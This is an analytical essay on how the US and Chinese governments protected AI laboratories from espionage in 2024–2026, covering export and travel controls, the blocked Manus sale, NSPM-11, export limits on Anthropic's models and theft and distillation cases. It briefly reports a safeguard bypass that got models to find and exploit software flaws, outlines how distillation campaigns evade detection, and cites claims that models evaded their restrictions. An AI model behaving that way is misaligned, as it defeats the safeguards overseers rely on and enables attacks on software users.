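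The government described AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as a double-edged sword (双刃剑) that could bring unpredictable risks and even reshape international security. In the English text of a passage on emerging fields, it wrote that China "has established" a system to regulate and assess "AI safety and security". The Chinese text uses a single word for "safety and security", and its verb, 构建, could also mean that officials were still building the system. The government also wrote that China had improved its protective measures for personnel, technology, infrastructure and management. It did not explain the measures for personnel, which could include vetting staff who might sell secrets.

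In the Chinese text, the government also admitted, in a list of risks inside the country, that others control some key core technologies (受制于人). The English text leaves this out. Xi had acknowledged a similar weakness to the Politburo in April. Again, the foreign danger that most concerned the government was dependence, and its solution was to develop the technology at home.

In its 2017 plan, the State Council aimed to have an initial set of AI laws and regulations by 2025. Elsewhere in the white paper, the government promised to speed up AI legislation and opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" (安全泛化), a common Chinese complaint about American trade restrictions. Within a year, China used a national security review to stop an American company from buying a maker of AI software.

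### Keeping technology and people in the country

China has done more to guard AI companies through controls on exports, travel and foreign investment than through policy statements. The export controls came first. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, China added several AI technologies, including the kind of software that recommends videos, to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export.

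Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that under such controls regulators may examine whether newer companies need approval to send core models, algorithms, source code or training methods abroad. Biden's memorandum called much the same things critical technical artifacts. The controls have evidently not stopped Chinese laboratories from publishing model weights openly, so they probably affect mainly those laboratories' unpublished work.

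Much of what outsiders know about the travel restrictions comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. On 28 February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Reuters' account of the story, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) noted that officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai had issued warnings, but that there was no official ban.

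The advice had become stricter by 2026. In May, Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad, according to an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). China had long placed such limits on nuclear scientists, important university researchers and managers of state companies. If the report is correct, the government had begun to extend them to some employees of private AI companies.

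On 15 September 2026, China published rules that allow exit bans on citizens whom officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The Commerce Ministry is among the agencies that can order a ban. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the rules were aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, but that it was unclear how officials would apply them, according to RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*.

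Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel, even for a short holiday, and that officials planned to add more names to the list. Bloomberg wrote that China regarded leading private-sector engineers as strategic assets, as relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The phrase is Bloomberg's and does not come from a published Chinese rule. Bloomberg also wrote that the policy might push ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before the state took an interest in them.

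A travel approval system is a sensible defence against foreign recruiters, who often prefer to approach people while they are abroad. It does not protect against hackers, and an engineer who resents losing a passport may be easier to recruit at home.

### The sale of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. A Chinese team founded the company, which moved its headquarters to Singapore in June 2025. The American company Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

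The Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the authorities summoned the company's two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

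The NDRC acted under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. Investors must notify the government before they gain control of a Chinese business in certain fields related to national security, including "key technologies" and important information technology. An investor with less than half the shares can count as having control if it can strongly influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A full review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the reviewers can extend the last. Zhou compares the system to CFIUS, the American committee that Biden had told to watch for foreign access to AI training techniques.

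The agency had never before publicly used this power to block a deal, according to *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, by the consultancy Trivium China. The agency announced the decision in one sentence, which left lawyers to guess at the reasons. Zhou suggests that officials were worried about losing agent technology developed largely in China, data connected to China and skilled staff. They may also have seen the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese regulation. Zhou thinks the main reason was probably that China did not want to strengthen a major American competitor.

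Trivium pointed out that the rules cover investment within China, whereas Meta had bought a company in Singapore. The agency might have argued that Manus still had enough of a presence in China, or that its technology should never have left, and its choice of argument would affect many other start-ups that had moved abroad. Trivium also said it was unclear how Beijing could enforce the order, since neither company was in China.

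Enforcement worked in this case. In August 2026, Manus told users that it would separate from Meta and become independent again, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). To complete the separation, it planned to delete data that some users had created since the purchase. If the report about the founders is accurate, the travel ban gave Beijing leverage over the company that the investment rules alone did not.

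Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told reporters that China views AI talent and capabilities as "a core national security asset" (ABC News, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). That is a reasonable interpretation of the government's decision to block the acquisition, although the NDRC did not use those words in its order.

### China's accusation of December 2024

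China has also accused the United States of stealing from its technology companies. On 18 December 2024 CNCERT, China's national centre for responding to cyber incidents, announced that it had dealt with two cyberattacks by a suspected American intelligence agency, which it did not name. According to *CNCERT handles two US cyberattacks targeting major Chinese tech firm, institution* (2024), a report in the Party-owned newspaper Global Times, the attackers took large amounts of commercial secrets from both victims.

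One victim was an institute that designs advanced materials. CNCERT said that from August 2024 intruders exploited a flaw in the institute's document security system, took over its software update server and used it to infect more than 270 computers. The other victim was a large company in smart energy and digital information. CNCERT said intruders broke into its email server in May 2023 through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, then took control of more than 30 devices at the company and its subsidiaries.

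CNCERT describes itself as non-governmental, but the state-owned *China Daily* has said the industry ministry leads it, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks*. The NSA and US Cyber Command did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's questions. Global Times' *Two investigative reports show recent cyberattacks on Chinese tech firms* (2025) says CNCERT published a report on each attack in January 2025.

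The accusation shows that China was publicly objecting to American espionage against companies by the end of 2024, but it is weak evidence about AI. Neither victim was described as an AI laboratory, and only CNCERT's assertion supports the claim that American intelligence was responsible. In its December notice, CNCERT also did not name any American company that had benefited, and both the American rule and the 2015 commitment depend on whether one did.

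### Whether either government names private laboratories

American officials have been more explicit than Chinese officials about protecting private AI companies. Biden's 2024 memorandum and Trump's 2025 action plan both called for protecting the companies' work from theft, although neither document names the companies.

In Chinese policy texts on AI from 2017 to 2025, the State Council, the Central Committee and Xi wanted private companies to innovate, lead national projects and put AI to use. The texts' main passages on AI do not single out private laboratories for protection from foreign spies. The NDRC's order on Manus does name a private AI company, but its purpose was to stop a sale.

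One likely reason is that China did not need a new text. Its Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers the theft of state secrets and of any documents or data related to "national security and interests". Prosecutors could probably apply the law to a frontier model's weights without a document giving AI laboratories special status.

The Chinese government also treats the country's AI laboratories as possible sources of leaks. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

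## The June 2026 memorandum and the turn to direct control

In the first half of 2026, while Beijing was undoing the sale of Manus, the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military contracts. It later required the company to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Between those steps, on 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25. In it he ordered security agencies to help willing companies protect their AI, and told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise gathering information on foreign AI.

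### Who controls a model the military depends on

Anthropic won a Defense Department contract in 2025. When the two sides renegotiated in early 2026, the department demanded the use of Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. This essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

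Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The case was still in court when Klare wrote in September. The label applies to the government's buying decisions and did not require Anthropic to change its models, but it put a good deal of the company's business at risk for keeping its restrictions.

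The NSA kept using Anthropic's technology despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In April, Axios reported that the agency was using Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. By August, according to a *New York Times* report that Defense One relayed, the agency was using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

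In May, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet on NSPM-11.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz both trace the new memorandum's contract provisions to the Anthropic dispute. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, explains the memorandum as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

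In section 2(c) of NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A laboratory that found a model behaving dangerously on a military network would therefore need the government's approval to switch it off.

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires it, for example to keep testing a company's model, but must report the waiver to two of the President's advisers within 30 days.

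These provisions bind companies only through contracts, so a laboratory that sells nothing to the security agencies can ignore them. For those that do sell to them, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Nguyen pointed out that Trump had settled who controls a deployed system but not whether the laboratory, the President's lawyers, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use of it.

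### Help for willing companies

In section 4(c) of the memorandum, Trump required the Defense Secretary (whom the administration calls the Secretary of War), the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. The partnerships are meant to help secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", including against malicious distillation. The officials can choose what each partnership contains.

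Trump's memorandum lists sharing threat intelligence first among the options that a partnership "may include". Biden's White House had promised such sharing only in a fact sheet, not in the memorandum itself.

Agencies may also help vet a company's staff. A laboratory can check where an applicant studied and worked, but it is unlikely to discover that a foreign intelligence service has approached the applicant's family, which an agency might know. The memorandum gives no rules for such cases, so a company could reject an engineer based on secret evidence that neither of them can examine. This is a concern for the industry because it employs many foreigners.

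The list also includes better physical and cyber security for "our Nation's data centers". This help could go to an ordinary commercial data centre, which the strict standard in the 2025 action plan did not cover. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) noted that data centres had recently become more attractive targets at times of international tension.

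The other options are joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses, security research that companies could not do alone, and technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", the companies that equip the armed forces. Those companies must also meet security requirements in their contracts, but under section 4(c) a laboratory could get similar support without a military contract or the same duties.

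The NSA is to carry out its role through its AI Security Center, which it has since renamed the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. According to its web page, the center's purpose is to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Section 4(c) extends that role to laboratories whose customers are mostly civilians.

### An order to collect on foreign AI

Under Section 4(e), which has no deadline, the Director of National Intelligence "shall prioritize the collection and analysis" of foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten American national security, economic security and strategic competitiveness. The State Department must then work out how to share the findings with allies.

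The 2025 action plan had only recommended such work, but Section 4(e) makes it a published collection priority. Although Trump named no country or company, the priority covers Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI if officials judge their work a threat.

The order covers every layer of the "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines to include chips, cloud services, training data, models and the security measures that protect models. Knowing how a foreign laboratory guards its weights would help an American hacker at least as much as it would help an analyst judge whether a third country could steal them.

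Agencies can do some of this work from open sources, but the order is also broad enough to cover intercepting messages and recruiting employees. Section 4(e) does not approve any particular operation, and the necessity test and other safeguards in Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence still apply to the NSA.

The terms "economic security" and "strategic competitiveness" are in tension with the competitive-advantage rule. If a Chinese laboratory sold a cheap model that took European customers from OpenAI, the Director could make the laboratory a priority as a threat to American competitiveness. The 2022 order would bar the NSA from stealing the laboratory's business plans to help OpenAI win the customers back, but not from stealing the same plans to find out whether allied governments will come to depend on Chinese AI for sensitive work.

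Trump did not amend the 2022 order, and he required agencies to carry out NSPM-11 "consistent with applicable law". The rule therefore still limits what the NSA may do with its new priority. But the Director who oversees this collection is also helping to form partnerships with American laboratories. If the NSA learned from a Chinese company's network how the company was distilling Claude, a warning to Anthropic would be legitimate threat intelligence. Anthropic would also learn something from it about how a competitor trains its models.

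### What changed from NSM-25

The main differences between the two public texts on matters that affect AI companies are these:

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting American AI | General policy of protecting companies' and universities' AI property, with government help where necessary: 3.2(a) | Partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, with a list of possible kinds of help: 4(c) |
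| Intelligence priorities | 90-day review to improve detection of foreign threats to American AI: 3.2(b)(i) | Priority for collection on foreign AI itself, with no deadline: 4(e) |
| Supply chain | List of weak points within 180 days, then continuing work to reduce the risks: 3.2(b)(ii) | General aim of a secure supply chain, but no such list |
| Foreign investment | Instruction to CFIUS to consider foreign access to AI secrets: 3.2(d) | No equivalent |
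| Foreign workers | Entry of skilled non-citizens as a national security priority: 3.1(b) | No equivalent, but possible help with vetting staff: 4(c) |
| Testing before public release | Voluntary tests, with a civilian institute in the lead: 3.3 | No equivalent; the order of 2 June covers early access |
| Control of deployed systems | No ban on a supplier's power to switch off a system | No disabling or material change without government approval: 2(c) |
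| Definitions | Frontier AI model and critical technical artifact: 7 | Neither term defined |

Dropping the instruction to CFIUS probably matters little, because the instruction had given the committee no new powers. Losing the definitions may matter more. Officials could use the definition of "critical technical artifact" to judge which secrets most needed protection, but the phrase "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" provides no such test. However, Trump named distillation as a threat, which Biden had not done in section 3.2.

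Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other CFR commentary, found "more continuity than change" in policy for the security agencies. He was writing mainly about the military's use of AI, for which both presidents made commanders responsible. His judgement also fits the protection of laboratories, where Trump kept Biden's aim and added detail, but not intelligence collection, at least in the public texts. The classified annex to NSM-25 may have contained something like section 4(e).

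### What agencies had delivered by October

The 120 days for forming partnerships ended on 3 October 2026, and there is little public evidence of results. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models" and that the agency was having many conversations with frontier model companies. He did not name the companies or describe any finished partnership, and much of the talk concerned the NSA's own use of models. Defense One explained that "access" could mean anything from using a company's online service to testing a model inside a government network.

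The most visible help came on 8 September, when the NSA (2026), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a warning about distillation by Chinese companies. The warning is the kind of threat intelligence that section 4(c) describes, but the NSA did not present it as a product of the memorandum, and agencies can publish a public advisory without a partnership.

The officials may have met the deadline without announcing it, since section 4(c) does not require them to publish anything and a laboratory that receives secret warnings has good reason not to disclose them. The classified annex to NSPM-11, due on 3 September, would also leave no public trace. Section 4(e) sets no deadline, and nobody outside the government can tell how far the agencies have carried it out.

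### Early access to new models

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave several agencies, including the NSA, 60 days to create secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". This category depends only on hacking ability, unlike those in Biden's order and memorandum.

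The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. In section 3(c), Trump ruled out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for releasing new models.

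Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense, 2026). A company can decline to hand over a model, but the NSA can still apply the label using a secret test that the company cannot contest. Koopman is right about the text, which lets agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". But the order binds agencies and attaches no duty to the label, so companies remain free to stay out.

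As with the tests in the action plan, taking part would give the government more material that a spy might want, possibly including a copy of an unreleased model. Trump seems to have expected this, since he made access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and to safeguards against insiders.

In August, the White House told developers that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, which companies can't recall after release. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promoted worldwide use of American open models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

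The order also shifted government testing towards the NSA. In his June *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd raised reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are accurate, outsiders lost one of their few ways to learn what the government knew about the models' dangers.

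### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing under his new scheme, the Commerce Department used its export powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed letter", a notice that one exporter needs a licence for particular items. The letter covered Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement did not legally contradict Trump's promise, which applied only to the section of the order that set up the scheme and did not limit the department's export powers.

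The department acted after an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to press reports cited in the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). With this method, a user could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick's letter omitted the exceptions for remote use and foreign employees that were in Biden's export rule of January 2025. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Only weeks before, it had been extending early access to a previous version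 of Mythos to about 150 more organisations, in a group spanning more than 15 countries.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. By using the second power, the US government formally treated a commercial AI service as something that foreign military intelligence services might use.

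Mayer Brown saw several weaknesses in the legal case:

- The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not identify the item.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
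- The military intelligence rule applies to specific countries, but Lutnick's licence requirement covered foreigners everywhere.

The firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

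Lutnick began easing the licence requirements on 26 June with a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining requirements on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he confirmed that exporting the models, or giving foreigners in the United States access to them, no longer required a licence.

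*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments. While it lasted, the licence requirement bound a company more directly than any other American measure of 2026. The commitments that replaced it are formally Anthropic's own, but the company made them under the threat of losing its foreign customers again.

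Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the controls. Some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch". A week before the first letter, Trump had ordered agencies to make sure that no supplier could cut off American forces in this way.

OpenAI avoided a licence requirement by cooperating. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, then made it public in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite the best one. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The remark had no legal force, and the next day anyone could subscribe to these models.

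### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September, companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In an executive order the same day, Trump directed agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?* The NSA's renamed security centre now uses the term throughout its web page.

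The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The Accord does not legally bind the companies. A company that missed the December deadline would be embarrassed and might lose goodwill in Washington, which has mattered more to laboratories since the June export controls. Under the Accord, the companies will hire auditors to examine their security controls, and those auditors may become targets for spies if they see how a laboratory protects its models.

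### How analysts in Washington and Shanghai read the shift

Klare saw the two June directives as a move to "a more cautious, custodial stance" after the administration had given companies a fairly free hand. He attributed the change to models that had evaded their restrictions, Mythos's hacking abilities, and the Anthropic dispute. His description fits the NSA's new testing role but fits NSPM-11 less well. Much of the memorandum is about getting commercial models to soldiers and analysts faster, and its testing rules cover the systems that security agencies use, not those that companies sell to the public.

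Horowitz worried less about the memorandum's wording than about whether anyone would trust the administration to follow it. Trump had made accountability and the rule of law central to the memorandum, but Horowitz thought the White House had spent the previous 18 months acting as if executive power had no limits. Nguyen wanted Congress to write the main safeguards into law.

Six researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai published the most detailed Chinese reading, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*, on 24 June 2026. They expect the United States to keep light rules for the industry while intervening strongly wherever security is at stake, and argue that this is not simply a move from deregulation to regulation. In their account, Trump first dismantled Biden's rules, then began to steer computing power and research towards national goals, and in 2026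 started to intervene directly in how companies release their models and the terms on which they sell them to the government.

The researchers think this brings leading laboratories closer to national strategic goals and redraws "the boundary between the state and industry". They describe section 4(c) as technical cooperation that ties laboratories, cloud companies and data centre operators more tightly to the security agencies. They also argue that the partnerships reduce companies' freedom to choose their partners and set their own safety limits. Section 4(c) does not support this last claim, since companies can refuse to take part and the help it lists concerns security. The claim fits the contract rules, the export controls and the government's role in choosing trusted partners much better.

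They use the Anthropic dispute to show that companies have less and less room to keep their own limits in national security contracts. But they also record the court's injunction and the NSA's continued reliance on Mythos. They note that the Commerce Department worries about dangerous abilities leaking abroad, while the NSA wants to use them. Overall, they describe companies that are under growing pressure but do not yet belong to the state.

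The researchers, who work at universities and do not speak for the Chinese government, worry about Section 4(e) mainly as a diplomatic tool. They expect Washington to use its findings on foreign AI to label risks and rally allies, and they warn that access to frontier models could divide the world into blocs. They do not argue that closer ties to American security agencies make the laboratories fair targets for Chinese spies.

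## Whether spying on AI labs followed the designations

A government that calls a technology vital to its security may also show foreign spies what to steal. If the American designations had that effect, attempts to spy on AI laboratories should have risen after Biden signed NSM-25 in October 2024. If the designations responded to an existing threat, some of the spying should have come before them. Both could be true, since spies who were already interested might have tried harder afterwards. Earlier cases can therefore disprove the claim that the designations created the threat, but not the claim that they increased it.

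The date of the spying matters more than the date of the news, which can come much later. The main public cases and accusations are these:

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Evidence that a state was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer copies AI files | May 2022 to May 2023 | March 2024 | Convicted of theft to benefit China; no public proof of state orders |
| Hacker reads OpenAI's internal discussions | Early 2023 | July 2024 | None; the company suspected a private individual |
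| Alleged penetration of every frontier laboratory | Unknown | April 2025 | China suspected, without published proof |
| Distillation of American models | Under way by April 2026 | Official statements in April and September 2026 | Officials mainly blame companies based in China |
| Recording device at OpenAI | September 2026 | October 2026 | Alleged contacts with Saudi officials; no espionage charge |
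| Surveillance of Palantir staff | Before November 2026 | November 2026 | US prosecutors allege that Russia directed it |
| Suspected approach to Nvidia's chief executive | Before November 2026 | November 2026 | Reported finding by US intelligence; China denies it |

### Theft before the memorandum

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. In March 2024, prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets. They later added economic espionage, and a jury convicted him of both in January 2026.

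David Feith wrote in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, that the files came to more than 2,000 pages and that Ding was secretly building a business in China at the time. Feith is a former State Department official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The Ding case has the best evidence of any on the list because a court tested it. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit a foreign government, or knew that he would. They did not have to show that that government had asked him to steal anything, and from the public evidence he looks more like an entrepreneur seeking official favour than an agent following orders.

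The Justice Department says Ding showed his employees a presentation that cited Chinese policies encouraging a domestic AI industry, and that he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. If any official text encouraged the theft, it was probably Chinese. China had called AI a strategic technology since 2017, while the first American order on large models came five months after Ding stopped copying.

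The *New York Times* revealed in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

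That belief may have been right, but no outside investigator could check it at the time. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Other employees had worried about security even before the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Their warnings are evidence that defences were weak. They don't show that spies got in, though a foreign service could have exploited the weaknesses well before Washington took an interest.

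Ding's theft is enough to show that American designations did not create the danger. Biden also wrote in NSM-25 that competitors had already used insiders and hacking to obtain American research. But the public record before October 2024 contains only two well-documented incidents, and there is no public proof that a state directed either.

### What experts said after it

In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risks, published a report on the security of American AI projects. The company claimed that spies, especially Chinese ones, had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab.

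The claim rested mainly on interviews with people who had worked in laboratories, data centres and the security services, many of them unnamed. *Time* reported that the researchers had also learned of an attack on a large technology company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property. The report contained no evidence that would let an outsider confirm a break-in at each laboratory. Its conclusion was an inference from poor defences, capable adversaries and the value of the laboratories' technology. That is a reasonable way to judge risk, and the conclusion may well be right, but nobody can count or date the break-ins. Although the report came out six months after NSM-25, any break-in it described could have begun years earlier.

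The House Intelligence Committee discussed spying on AI labs on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the attacks of September 2001. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, said that China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, said that foreign spies were now targeting more private companies.

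The headline is more definite than the article's evidence. The witnesses reasoned from what China would want and what it had stolen before, such as data on military aircraft, and the article describes no specific break-in at a laboratory. But H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser in his first term, said the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies and researchers inside American companies. That could explain the short list of early cases, since some spying may have gone unrecorded because few people were looking for it.

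In his own testimony to the committee, Feith called the laboratories' capabilities "strategic national assets" and "prime targets for foreign intelligence services". He attributed both to what the companies have built, and did not argue that the capabilities became targets because they were called assets. He compared the laboratories with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies penetrated that project despite its isolation and secrecy, whereas today's AI researchers travel, publish and change jobs.

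Feith opened with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which China's army attacks American military networks using a frontier model stolen from a laboratory. He told the committee that the country had already seen pieces of each part of this scenario. The pieces involving the laboratories were distillation and Ding's theft. He cited no case in which a foreign state had obtained a frontier model's weights.

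### Copying a model through the front door

Distillation is the best documented way Chinese companies have taken abilities from American models. According to Feith, the White House said in April 2026 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate campaigns to distil American frontier systems through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

In their joint warning of 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency blamed AI companies based in China (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). They called the methods "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

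In such a campaign, a company that wants its model to write better code might open many accounts with an American laboratory, some through resellers that hide where the customer is. It would spread thousands of programming problems across them so that no single account attracts attention. It would then collect the answers and any reasoning the American model displays, and train its own model to produce similar answers.

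The company sends questions to a service that the laboratory sells to the public and keeps the replies, without ever entering the laboratory's network. This probably breaches the terms of use, and it may also be fraud if the company lied to open the accounts. A hacker who copies the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that the laboratory has blocked or never released, while a company that distills the model gets a partial imitation and has to pay for its own chips and training. Feith is right, though, that the copied abilities could still be strategically important.

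The 2015 commitment also binds only governments, so it does not cover a private company that distils a competitor's model on its own initiative. It could apply only if the company's government ordered the campaign or knowingly helped. The fact that a company is based in China does not establish either, even though the Chinese government supports the AI industry in general.

The evidence for distillation itself is fairly good. Laboratories can see which accounts send thousands of similar questions, and three American agencies signed the warning. It is harder to prove that a particular Chinese model learned from the answers, because its developer can keep the training data secret.

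Distillation campaigns are weak evidence of whether designations attract spies. A Chinese developer can see how good Claude is by using it, and has a commercial reason to copy it whatever American officials call it. If these campaigns counted as state espionage, recorded cases would increase sharply after October 2024, but most of the increase would come from companies copying a competitor.

### The cases of autumn 2026

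On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The company concluded it had been there for about two days. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

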